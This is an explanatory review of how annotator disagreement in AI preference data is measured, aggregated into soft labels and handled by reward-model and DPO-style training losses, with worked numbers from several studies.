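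Training on three-way choices instead of pairs gave a modest benefit in Chidambaram and colleagues' experiment. They simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and each user made one choice. Their method sorts users into types and trains a model for each. For the opposite personalities, the best of the resulting models predicted 58.4% of preferences correctly with three-way choices, compared with 51.5% and 55.0% with pairs. For the third personality, accuracy fell slightly, from 65.1% to 63.4%. Models trained on more data with the true personality labels reached 71% to 77%.

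### Consistent but weak preferences

None of these methods measures how much people care. Repeating a comparison separates choice noise from divided preferences, but a person can make the same choice every time and barely care about the outcome. In the earlier technical-term and joke examples, everyone has a preference and always sticks to it. Both panels therefore have an average direction of 0.2, persistent disagreement of 0.96 and no ties, although average utility favours A in one and B in the other. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves more generally that anonymous preferences can't reveal average utility.

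Consistency carries some information about strength. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants were less consistent when they had called a response "slightly better" than when they had called it "much better", so the researchers left the "slightly better" judgments out of a later test. But the scale confound again affects comparisons between people, or between different kinds of question, because a weak preference can be more consistent than a strong one if it is about something easier to judge.

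Choices among three responses have the same limitation, because they reveal how strong people's preferences are only relative to the noise in their choices. An abstain button filters out some weak preferences, but each person decides how small a difference is worth reporting, and every vote for A still counts the same, however strong the preference behind it.

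## How do label aggregation methods read disagreement?

Methods for combining several people's labels usually treat disagreement as error. They assume that each item has one correct label and use the votes to infer it. A soft label from such a method is the probability that an answer is correct, which can be close to 0 or 1 even when the vote share is 0.6. Other researchers want to keep the disagreement in the data, because many questions have more than one reasonable answer.

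### Majority vote

Majority vote is a good way to establish a fact if each annotator is right more often than not and makes mistakes independently of the others, a result known as Condorcet's jury theorem (1785). If each annotator is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time with three annotators, 84% with five and 92% with eleven.

Under these assumptions, confidence in the winning answer depends on the margin of votes rather than the share. Suppose every annotator has an accuracy of 0.6, and A and B are equally likely to be right before anyone votes. A's vote share is 0.6 after votes of 3 to 2, 6 to 4 and 60 to 40, but the probability that A is right is 0.60, 0.69 and 0.9997 respectively.

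Majority votes usually improve accuracy less in practice than they would if annotators' mistakes were independent. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, taking the majority of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Agreement would have reached 81% if the researchers had always been right and the annotators' mistakes had been independent. The gap could come from shared mistakes, the researchers' own inconsistency or real differences in taste.

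### The Dawid–Skene model

Majority vote gives a careful annotator and a careless one the same weight. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rate without an answer key. They studied patient records, where several doctors may take a history from the same patient and nobody knows the true answers.

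In the model, each item has a hidden true label, each label has a frequency, and each annotator has a set of error rates. The error rates depend on the true label, because a doctor may often miss a symptom but rarely report one that isn't there. The key assumption, according to *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), is that annotators' answers are independent of one another given the true label.

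If researchers knew the error rates, they could calculate the probability of each label. If they knew the labels, they could count each person's errors. Since they know neither, they alternate between the two, in steps that *DAiSEE* (2016) lists for its own use of the method, on ratings of boredom and frustration in video clips:

1. Guess the correct label for each item from the annotators' answers, for example by majority vote.
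2. Compare each annotator's answers with these guesses to estimate their error rates.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate the most likely label for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

Suppose that this process has estimated an accuracy of 0.6 for three annotators and 0.9 for two others, whichever answer is right. The three choose A and the two choose B, so the vote share for A is 0.6. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, then

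P(these votes if A is right) = 0.6³ × 0.1² = 0.00216

P(these votes if B is right) = 0.4³ × 0.9² = 0.05184

P(A is right) = 0.00216/(0.00216 + 0.05184) = 0.04

The calculation amounts to a weighted vote, with each person's vote weighted by their log odds of being right. An accuracy of 0.9 gives a weight of 2.20 and an accuracy of 0.6 gives 0.405, so one vote from an annotator with 0.9 accuracy outweighs five from annotators with 0.6 accuracy. Someone who guesses at random has a weight of zero. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives a similar example in which two of three annotators chose the same label, but that label has a probability of only 0.11, partly because it is rare.

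Aggregation methods can estimate annotators' accuracies because good annotators tend to agree with one another. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) describes this reliance on agreement as "a popularity contest for labels". Two annotators with an accuracy of 0.9 give the same answer 82% of the time, compared with 52% for two with an accuracy of 0.6 and 58% for a mixed pair.

Dawid–Skene works well when each item has a correct label. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated 1,500 items with known labels and twelve annotators: five experts, five mediocre annotators and two who were right at most half the time. With three to seven votes per item, Dawid–Skene recovered the true label six to seven percentage points more often than majority vote. Its advantage was still at least three points without the two worst annotators.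 The simulated annotators made independent mistakes, as the method requires.

### When there is no right answer

If annotators have different tastes, the same calculation counts a minority's taste as unreliability. Suppose ten people compare many pairs of chatbot responses and never make a mistake. On 70% of the pairs, one response is plainly better and everyone chooses it. On the other 30%, six people always choose the fuller answer and four always choose the shorter one.

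Dawid–Skene starts from the majority vote, which matches the six annotators' choice on every pair. It therefore estimates that the six are always right and the other four are wrong 30% of the time. With those error rates, the fuller answer is correct with probability 1, so the estimates stop changing and a vote share of 0.6 becomes a soft label of 1.0. If the four had disagreed with the six on more than half the pairs, their estimated accuracy would be below 0.5 and their weight would be negative. Each of their votes for the shorter answer would then count as evidence for the fuller one.

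An aggregation method can also choose the minority's label for the wrong reason. In the worked case, the two annotators with an accuracy of 0.9 might share a taste, while the other three have less in common. The two would then agree with each other unusually often and so look like experts.

Developers can sometimes detect the problem, because differences in taste violate the independence assumption. Four people who each made independent mistakes on 30% of pairs would all be wrong on about 0.8% of them. In the example above, the four "err" together on 30%. Developers who see this pattern can conclude that the model is wrong, but not that taste is the cause, since a difficult factual question can also mislead several people at once.

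### Keeping the distribution

Plank (2022) named the opposing programme "human label variation" in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*. The term means plausible variation in how people label the same item, as distinct from errors caused by, for example, lapses of attention. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all be right. A single correct label makes sense for "Does this image contain a bird?" but often not for "Is this comment toxic?". For questions like the second, Plank wants researchers to publish every annotator's label and to test models against the whole distribution of labels.

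Much of the evidence comes from language inference, where people read one sentence and judge whether another is true. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tested whether disagreement in these judgments was only noise around one true answer. They showed each of about 500 sentence pairs to 50 people, who moved a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". If the disagreement were only noise, they reasoned, the ratings for a pair should form a single bell curve. They fitted one curve, and then a mixture of several, to most of the ratings for each pair and checked which better predicted ten ratings they had held back.

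One curve was enough to describe the ratings for most pairs, but for 20% of them, the ratings included a substantial second group. People disagreed, for example, about whether swatting something necessarily means hitting it hard. In a follow-up experiment, more context did not settle the disagreements. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 when people saw single words to 0.41 with full sentences and 0.56 with a whole paragraph. Longer texts are more tiring to judge, which could explain some of the increase.

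These results show that a new sample of people would split in a similar way. But nobody rated a pair twice, so the results don't rule out that some people waver between two readings of a sentence.

In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) built the ChaosNLI dataset by collecting 100 labels for each of 4,645 items. For two of its three parts, they chose items on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. With 100 labels, the majority answer changed for 25% of the items in one of these parts and 32% in the other.

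Two of their examples show how little a 3 to 2 vote can tell us about how a larger group would vote. In one, annotators judged whether a woman on a bench wearing headphones is listening to music. Three of the first five said yes, but 93 of the next 100 said they couldn't tell from the text. In the other, annotators judged whether a person gliding under a huge parachute is "falling to safety". The first five also split 3 to 2, and the next 100 split 50 to 50.

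The distributions were reproducible. A separate group gave another 100 labels per item for a sample of 200 items from each part. The distance between the two groups' distributions (where 0 means identical) averaged 0.04 to 0.07, compared with 0.30 to 0.38 for a guess that gives every answer equal probability.

Researchers who keep disagreement still have to remove careless work, but they can't identify it by measuring agreement on the same items. Nie and colleagues therefore mixed in test items on which more than 95% of 50 people had already agreed, and blocked annotators who got fewer than 75% of them right. For another dataset, VariErr, annotators explained their labels and then judged whether each explanation was valid. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, conclude that explanations help but don't fully separate error from real variation. They still argue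 that diversity of opinion is worth preserving for its own sake, including in the data used to train chatbots.

### What soft labels improve

The clearest evidence that soft labels help training comes from image classification. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) asked 2,571 people to sort 10,000 tiny, blurry images into ten categories, such as cat, dog and ship, and collected about 51 judgments per image in a dataset named CIFAR10H. They trained each of eight types of classifier twice, once on the single correct category and once on the distribution of human answers.

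| Test images | Accuracy, hard labels | Accuracy, soft labels | Reduction in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 83.5% | 84.5% | 29% |
| Less familiar, such as zebras for "horse" | 49.4% | 51.4% | 38% |

Training on soft labels improved cross-entropy far more than accuracy. Cross-entropy penalises a classifier for giving the correct category a low probability, with especially large penalties for confident mistakes. Classifiers trained on soft labels were much less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right.

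Each of these images has a correct category, and the researchers scored the classifiers against it. The soft labels helped because people's mistakes contain information about how an image looks. If a fifth of people take a cat for a dog, the picture probably looks somewhat like a dog. The result therefore supports using soft labels to record uncertainty about a fact, but it provides little evidence about how well they represent differences in taste.

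*A Case for Soft Loss Functions* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2020) extended the finding to other tasks, but the benefit depends on the data. A survey by Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2021) found that training on soft labels alone beat training on aggregated or even "gold" labels when a large dataset had many good judgments per item. On other datasets, combining gold and soft labels usually did best at predicting the single accepted answer.

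### Predicting who disagrees

Since 2021, a series of competitions called Learning with Disagreements has tested how well models predict variation in people's labels. The first used text and images, and only one of its tasks, judging humour, was subjective. The second, in 2023, focused on subjective judgments such as whether a text is hateful or misogynistic.

*SafeWebUH at SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Shahriar and Solorio, 2023), an entry in the second competition, compared two ways of predicting a soft label. One trained a language model directly on the vote shares, and the other trained a separate model for each annotator and averaged the predictions. One dataset contained tweets about Brexit, labelled for hate speech by three Muslim immigrants to the UK and a control group of three others. Modelling each annotator reduced cross-entropy from 0.31 to 0.17 on this dataset, and from 0.58 to 0.27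 on Arabic tweets labelled for sexism. It was slightly worse at predicting the majority label on both datasets.

Shahriar and Solorio suggest that direct training does worse because it mainly approximates the "intensity" of a text, though they did not test this explanation separately. The Brexit dataset shows why treating disagreement as intensity is risky. If the three immigrant annotators call a tweet hateful and the three in the control group don't, its soft label is 0.5. A model trained on that number alone can't distinguish this tweet from one that all six found borderline.

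In the third competition, held in 2025, participants predicted both the distribution of labels and each annotator's own answer. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports that the three best systems all predicted individual annotators' answers first and derived the label distribution from those predictions. In the winning system, examples of an annotator's earlier labels greatly improved the results, while age, gender and other demographic information made almost no difference.

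Predicting individual annotators' labels was still hard. On a dataset of online replies, the best system got 28.9% of irony judgments wrong, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most common label. The competition tested only annotators whose earlier labels were in the training data, so its results may not carry over to new annotators.

### Categories and degrees

A distribution over categories also leaves out how strongly annotators feel. If four of ten people call a comment offensive, their labels don't show whether they found it mildly rude or deeply hurtful. Xu and colleagues argue that adding a "tie" option to comparisons preserves information about the strength of preferences as well as their direction. But a tie option, like an abstain button, doesn't distinguish mild preferences from strong ones.

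Rating scales record more, but they often measure the degree of something other than strength of preference. In Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's experiment, people used a slider to rate how likely a statement was to be true, and a person can be certain of that without caring about it. The researchers also rescaled each person's ratings in every batch to have the same average and spread. This removes differences in how people use a slider, but if the ratings had measured strength of preference, it would also have removed the difference between people who cared a great deal about most items and people who cared little about any.

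## Why do annotators disagree about AI responses, and how strongly?

Annotators seem to disagree about AI responses mainly because they want different things, such as a shorter answer or a different format, and their preferences are often strong. In two large datasets, 11% and 15% of all response pairs had annotators with strong preferences on both sides. But people also change their answers when asked again, and sometimes have to choose between two responses when they would accept either.

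### Strong preferences on both sides

The most direct evidence comes from *Diverging Preferences*, a study of two datasets made up mostly of real user requests. In the first, MultiPref, four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. They picked a response or declared a tie, and anyone who picked one also said whether it was significantly or slightly better. In the second, HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each response in about 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instead of comparing the two directly. *Diverging Preferences* counts a one-point difference in these scores as a slight preference and a difference of two or more as a significant one.

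A pair of responses counted as "diverging" if annotators disagreed about which was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. That was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Pairs with only mild disagreement didn't count, so the share with any disagreement is higher.

The study also measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. It squared the size of each disagreement, so a split between "A significantly better" and "B significantly better" counts 16 times as much as one between "A slightly better" and a tie. Kappa was low for both datasets, at 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

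The results on strength make it possible to divide the pairs into three groups:

| Annotators' preferences | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Diverging, significant on both sides | 11% | 15% |
| Diverging, significant on one side only | 28% | 9% |
| Not diverging | 61% | 76% |

Annotators on both sides had strong preferences in more than a quarter of the diverging pairs in MultiPref and more than 60% of those in HelpSteer2. A split vote is therefore not a reliable sign that people hardly cared. Yet the reward models the researchers tested often favoured one response as clearly on diverging pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed.

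Occasional slips can't fully explain the disagreement. If all four annotators strongly preferred the same response on every pair, but each entered the wrong answer 3% of the time, about 11% of pairs would show strong preferences on both sides. But the annotators would agree almost perfectly on the rest, and kappa would be far higher than 0.268. Widespread random answering, however, could produce both low agreement and strong opposition.

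The public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out much of this disagreement. *HelpSteer2* (2024), the paper that introduced the dataset, collected up to five judgments per response and kept the three that agreed most. It also removed annotators who often disagreed with others. These and other checks raised kappa for the helpfulness scores from 0.465 to 0.706. Like the Dawid–Skene method, such rules can treat unusual tastes as careless work. *Diverging Preferences* avoided this problem by using all the original judgments.

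### Causes of disagreement

To find out what divided the annotators, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of ten causes. Three of the researchers then classified another 50 pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
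| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| An unclear request that the responses interpret differently | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
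| Refusal because the model can't do the task | 4% | 4% |

One user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response listed factors to consider in 356 words, while the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Another user told the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database. In one response, the chatbot described itself as a robust, scalable server. In the other, it displayed a command prompt and waited for input. People might understandably disagree about which response is better in either pair.

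The mix of causes depends on the prompts in a dataset. Disagreements about how to refuse were common in MultiPref, which includes prompts from a dataset about harmful requests, but the researchers found none in their HelpSteer2 sample. The samples are small, so a figure such as 38% could easily be off by ten points.

More seriously, the list has no category for annotators who chose at random. The "errors" category covers mistakes in the responses, which one annotator may miss and another may consider serious. Almost any two responses differ in length or format, so a researcher can usually find a plausible reason for a vote even if the voter had none. The researchers agreed only moderately on the causes, with a kappa of just under 0.6. Their results are good evidence of how the responses in divided pairs differ, but weaker evidence of why each person voted as they did.

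*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a follow-up to HelpSteer2, used a language model to classify the reasons that annotators wrote for their preferences. About 90% mentioned factors close to the dataset's official criteria, such as helpfulness and correctness, and only 5.9% mentioned style. These explanations are compatible with the previous result, though they seem to differ from it. Length and complexity were among the official criteria, so they didn't count as style, and the instructions told annotators to focus on substance. People can also give the same reason for opposite choices. One annotator may call the long answer about necklaces more helpful because it is thorough, while another calls the short one more helpful because it gets to the point.

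Written reasons can also be unreliable. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to compare pairs of AI responses and explain each choice on a separate page, which showed the response they had picked. Four times per person, the page secretly showed the other response instead. Participants reported the swap in only 9% of the 200 cases. One participant chose an answer that linked Lucifer to the planet Venus, then praised the rejected answer, which said Lucifer is a planet, for its "specific and accurate information".

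Wu concludes that annotators partly construct their preferences in response to how researchers ask for them. But the experiment is better evidence about how people explain their choices than about how they make them, because the swap happened after people had chosen. By then they could no longer see both responses, so many may have forgotten which unfamiliar text they picked. Some people's explanations still matched their original choice, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps.

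### Do people agree more when they feel strongly?

If vote shares measured strength of preference, people should agree more on pairs where they feel strongly. Testing this requires a dataset that records both strength and several judgments per pair. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) introduced one such dataset, with about 40,000 pairs covering general requests, science, programming and languages other than English.

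In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) used this dataset to check whether strength predicts agreement. They set aside one annotator's vote at a time and checked whether it matched the choice of the remaining annotators. The votes matched 96.35% of the time when the strength score was 1 to 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 3, and always matched when it was higher. The correlation between strength and agreement was 0.29 across 7,165 votes in the smaller part of the dataset and 0.30 across 57,566 votes in the larger part.

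This supports a link between strength and agreement, but only for one kind of pair. Khorasani and colleagues included a vote only if all the other annotators had chosen the same response. This excludes every pair with at least two people on each side, where strong feelings and low agreement are most likely to occur together. The researchers caution that the perfect scores don't mean that annotators always agree, and they note that the scale confound applies to their test.

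Groups of annotators can also differ in what they mean by a "strong" preference. In HelpSteer3, annotators from one company more often called a response "better" or "much better", while those from another company, who worked on the multilingual part, more often chose "slightly better". The dataset's developers suspect that the first company trained its annotators, explicitly or implicitly, to give stronger judgments. If so, the 11% and 15% figures may also depend partly on how annotators learned to use the scale.

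### Answers that change

Ghafouri and colleagues use survey research to argue that some choices express no preference. In 1964, Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, gave nearly unrelated answers. Researchers call an answer with no opinion behind it a *non-attitude*. A *constructed preference* is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever seems important.

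The researchers first looked at PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses during conversations. They found 44 cases in which the same person gave the same response to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. In one of the constructed preferences, a person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and later 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases looked like confusion or inattention, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

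These numbers don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected the cases for being inconsistent. The classification also depends on their judgment about whether anyone could have a stable preference about the content. All 25 non-attitudes involved factual answers or routine exchanges such as greetings and thanks, where little was at stake.

In a second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's ratings of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. In 71% of 281 cases, the two ratings were within 15 points of each other, but in 17% they were more than 30 points apart. One person rated a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 and a reworded version 0.

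PluriHarms also reports that filtering out inconsistent annotators reverses 18.6% of majority verdicts, but this result uses a different measure. The researchers grouped the prompts by subject, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a subject, compared with random selections of that person's ratings. They then split the annotators at the median. The more consistent half rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average. In simulated panels of five, the majority verdict on some prompts depended on which half the panel came from.

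One reason to be careful with this result is that it's unclear which reversals the 18.6% counts. The paper's appendix reports 17 reversals for panels from the more consistent half of annotators and 11 for panels from the less consistent half. If the 18.6% counts only the 17, the analysis covered about 91 prompts. If it counts all 28, the analysis covered about 150, and leaving out the less consistent annotators reversed only about 11% of verdicts.

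The second is that prompts about the same subject can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Someone who rates a question about the warning signs of self-harm as harmless and a request for methods as very harmful is making a sensible distinction, but their ratings will look less consistent than those of someone who rates everything about self-harm as very harmful. This could explain why the "consistent" annotators were stricter, and filtering may therefore remove careful judgments along with careless ones.

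Scores on a 100-point scale may also be less stable than choices between two responses. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two responses is sometimes more direct, but people change these choices too. In the three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants favoured the same response in 34 of the 46 cases where they had first called it "much better" (74%) and in 17 of the 29 where they had called it "slightly better" (59%). Strong preferences may be more stable, but the gap of 15 percentage points has a standard error of about 11, so it could be due to chance. The researchers had selected pairs whose responses differed substantially, and people may change their minds more often about more similar responses.

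### Accepting more than one response

A forced choice can also make people look more divided than they are. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge AI responses to prompts on local issues, such as religion, language and work. Three people judged the responses to each of the 107 prompts. They marked each of three responses as acceptable or unacceptable and explained why, instead of choosing the best one.

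Participants accepted more than one response in 70% of their 321 judgments, exactly one in 28% and none in 2%. On 79% of prompts, at least two responses were acceptable to a majority. A method that keeps only the most widely accepted response would discard the other acceptable ones. For example, one prompt was about using the Malay language in a private company. All three participants accepted a response with practical advice, and two also accepted one that explored the tension between national identity and business customs.

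Participants accepted 65% of the responses they saw. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, at least two would have had majority support on about 80% of prompts, close to the 79% observed. The 79% figure therefore shows that people were willing to accept several answers, but not that they agreed on which ones. Their written explanations are better evidence that the choices weren't arbitrary, because they gave specific reasons for accepting the responses that would have been discarded. However, the sample was small, and the researchers chose topics on which they expected several reasonable answers.

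An annotator can find two responses acceptable and still prefer one, but accepting both limits how much they lose if the other wins. The vote share doesn't measure this loss, which matters a great deal to a developer deciding whether to train a chatbot to give the winning response.

### The likely mixture

The data support a mixture of all four explanations: weak preferences, real division, error and absent preferences. Real division probably accounts for a large part of the disagreement, but nobody has measured its exact share. *Diverging Preferences* reports no repeated judgments, so it can't show how many of the strong disagreements would persist if the same annotators judged the responses again.

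The retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* allows a rough guess at how many disagreements would last. If strong preferences in the larger datasets were equally stable, two annotators with opposing strong preferences would both repeat their choices after three days about 55% of the time, compared with 25% if both were guessing. About 6% of all response pairs in MultiPref and 8% in HelpSteer2 would then still divide the same two people. This estimate relies on a retest of ten people doing a different task, and it leaves out milder disagreements, which can also last.

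Weak preferences are common too. In 28% of MultiPref pairs, the significant preferences were all on one side. The published figures don't show whether that side usually won the vote. When it lost, the pair resembled the earlier joke, which a majority mildly enjoyed and a minority found insulting.

Annotators probably lack a preference most often for routine content, such as greetings, where choosing the wrong response does little harm. Errors are harder to identify, because an annotator who changes their answer may have made a mistake or really changed their mind.

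## What does training do with a 60/40 label?

The effect of a 0.6 label depends on the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Some losses use the label as a target, so training stops widening the reward gap once it reaches a certain size. Others use it as a weight, which controls how much the model learns from the pair but doesn't limit the gap.

### Soft cross-entropy

Let *p* be the label for response A, *d* the reward gap, and *q* = 1/(1 + exp(−*d*)) the Bradley–Terry probability that A wins. The standard loss for a soft label is cross-entropy:

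loss = −*p* log *q* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*)

The slope of this loss with respect to the gap is *q* − *p*. When the gap is zero, *q* is 0.5 and the slope is −0.1, so training raises the gap. At a gap of 0.405, *q* is 0.6 and the slope is zero, so this pair stops changing the gap. If training on similar pairs has already raised the gap to 2.2, *q* is 0.9 and this pair lowers it.

Training on the ten votes separately has the same best fit as training on a soft label. At a gap of 0.405, each vote for A pushes the gap up by 0.4 and each vote for B pushes it down by 0.6, so six votes for A cancel four for B. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) prove in *Same Target, Different Basins* that drawing one vote at random at each step also gives the same average slope. The steps are noisier, with an extra variance of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.24 for this pair and zero for a unanimous one. Ten separate votes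 also count ten times in the total loss, while a soft label counts once unless the developer gives it more weight.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Bradley–Terry model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the reward gap. So the gap reflects strength of preference only under the conditions described earlier, such as a shared utility for each response.

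### A hard majority label

If the developer records only that A won, *p* is 1 and the loss becomes −log *q*. Its slope with respect to the gap is −(1 − *q*), which approaches zero as the gap grows but never reaches it. A larger gap always gives a lower loss, so no finite gap minimizes it.

In practice, the gap stays finite because training ends and the model uses the same weights for other pairs. But the hard label is the same as it would be if all ten annotators had agreed, so it doesn't train the model to give this pair a smaller gap than a unanimous one. A hard label makes sense if the four votes for B were mistakes, or if the developer wants the majority's choice to win however narrow the majority.

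### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) applies the same calculation to the language model itself. According to Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, it appeared in May 2023, when many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF with open models. DPO needs no separate reward model, because it calculates a response's score from how much more likely the response has become since training began. If π is the model's probability of writing a response and π₀ is the starting model's probability, the reward gap is

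*d* = β · log( [π(A)/π(B)] / [π₀(A)/π₀(B)] )

The fraction inside the logarithm is the factor by which training has multiplied the odds of A over B. The coefficient β works like the penalty in RLHF, so a higher β keeps the model closer to its starting point.

Ordinary DPO uses hard labels, and its loss is again −log *q*. With an infinite gap, the model would never write B, whatever the value of β, so the penalty can't prevent this if training continues long enough.

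With a soft label of 0.6, the target is again a gap of 0.405, but its effect on the model's behaviour depends on β. As in RLHF, the odds of A over B should grow by a factor of exp(0.405/β). If the starting model is equally likely to write either response, the trained model should favour A by 60 to 40 when β is 1, matching the annotators, but by 98 to 2 when β is 0.1. A low β can therefore turn a narrow majority into near-certainty even if the reward gap fits the votes perfectly. When the model can give many different responses, the result also depends on which of them the dataset compares.

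### Label smoothing as an assumed error rate

Conservative DPO, also from 2023, allows for mistakes in hard labels. The developer assumes that a proportion ε of the labels name the wrong winner and trains with

loss = −(1 − ε) log *q* − ε log(1 − *q*)

Machine-learning researchers call this label smoothing. If ε is 0.1, the target probability is 0.9 and the target gap is 2.20 for every pair, however the annotators voted. If the developer sets ε to 0.4 for a pair on which annotators split six to four, the formula is the same as soft cross-entropy with a label of 0.6. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* uses conservative DPO this way, with a separate soft label for each pair.

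The two uses share a formula but interpret the 0.4 differently. As a vote share, it means that 40% of annotators chose B. As an error rate, it means that A is really better and 40% of labels are wrong. In that case, a target of 0.405 is merely cautious, and a developer who trusts the error rate could go further and correct for it. For each vote, the corrected loss is 1 − ε times the loss for the recorded winner, minus ε times the loss for the other response, all divided by 1 − 2ε. Averaged over six votes for A and four for B, the weight on "A wins" is

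(0.6 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.4)/(1 − 0.8) = 1

and the weight on "B wins" is 0. This is the same as a hard label for A, so training again has no finite optimum.

Researchers often infer errors from disagreement. *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) treats agreement rates of 60 to 70% between annotators as a sign of significant noise. Annotators would agree at those rates if each independently made mistakes 18 to 28% of the time, but differences in taste could also produce them. *ROPO* (2024) cites noise levels of 20 to 40% across many studies, and it counts both ambiguous and incorrect preferences as noise.

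### Using the share as a weight

Geometric averaging changes how much the model learns from a pair. In the DPO formula, it replaces the probability of the winning response with π(A)^*p* · π(B)^(1−*p*), and the probability of the losing response with π(A)^(1−*p*) · π(B)^*p*. When one is divided by the other, most of the powers cancel, and the loss becomes

loss = −log( 1 / (1 + exp(−(2*p* − 1)*d*)) )

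For a label of 0.6, the multiplier 2*p* − 1 is 0.2, so a gap of 1 counts as 0.2 in the loss. A unanimous label has a multiplier of 1, which gives ordinary DPO, and an even split has a multiplier of 0, so the model learns nothing from it.

The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the gap of a 60/40 pair. Positive numbers raise the gap and negative numbers lower it.

| Current reward gap | Hard label | Soft cross-entropy | Geometric averaging |
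|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.50 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 0.405 | +0.40 | 0 | +0.096 |
| 2.2 | +0.10 | −0.30 | +0.078 |
| 5 | +0.007 | −0.39 | +0.054 |

Soft cross-entropy and geometric averaging start with the same push, *p* − 0.5, for any label. Soft cross-entropy then moves the gap toward a target, while geometric averaging keeps raising it. With a 60/40 label, geometric averaging pushes harder than a hard label once the gap passes about 2.5, because it scales the gap down to a fifth of its real size. It therefore slows learning on divided pairs but doesn't limit how large the gap can eventually get.

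Identity preference optimization (IPO), another variant, shows the contrast between targets and weights more clearly. It penalises the squared distance between the logarithm of the change in odds and a fixed target, 1/(2β). With β at 0.1, the target for a hard label is 5, which multiplies the odds of A by about 148. The conservative version multiplies the target by 2*p* − 1, so a label of 0.6 has a target of 1, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The geometric version keeps the target at 5 but multiplies the loss by (2*p* − 1)², which is 0.04 for the same label.

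A weight is reasonable if a close vote means the comparison is uninformative. But if half of all users strongly prefer one response and half strongly prefer the other, a developer may want to keep the model balanced between them. Conservative DPO does this by pulling the odds back towards the starting model's odds whenever training on other pairs has moved them. Geometric averaging would not correct the imbalance.

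None of these losses gives the right result in the earlier example of the joke, which six people mildly enjoyed and four found insulting. Average utility favours the response without the joke, but all of the losses raise the gap from zero in favour of the joke. Some developers add a required margin to the loss and set it by how far annotators agree, but that margin also depends only on the votes.

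### Soft labels without votes

Many soft labels don't come from human votes. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) lists three ways to get one from an AI judge, a language model that compares responses. Developers can ask the judge the same question several times and average its answers, ask it to state a number, or read the probability it assigns to each possible answer.

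*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization* used the last method. The researchers gave Google's PaLM 2-L model a prompt and two responses, followed by "The more preferable output is:", and compared the probabilities of "(1)" and "(2)" as the next piece of text. They then swapped the responses and averaged the results, because AI judges can favour a response for its position.

A label of 0.6 from this method measures one judge's uncertainty. Likewise, a judge that picks A in six out of ten repeated queries is more like one person wavering than ten people voting. If developers train a judge to predict human vote shares, its probabilities may come close to those shares, but developers can't assume this of every judge.

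The labels from PaLM 2-L suggest that the difference can be large. On the original response pairs in popular datasets of summaries and conversations, its labels were concentrated between 0.95 and 1. If people voted with those probabilities, any two would agree on at least 90% of such pairs. Wang and colleagues cite agreement rates of 60 to 70% from annotation at OpenAI and Anthropic, which produced these datasets. To get a wider range of labels, the researchers who used PaLM 2-L had to create new response pairs that were closer in quality.

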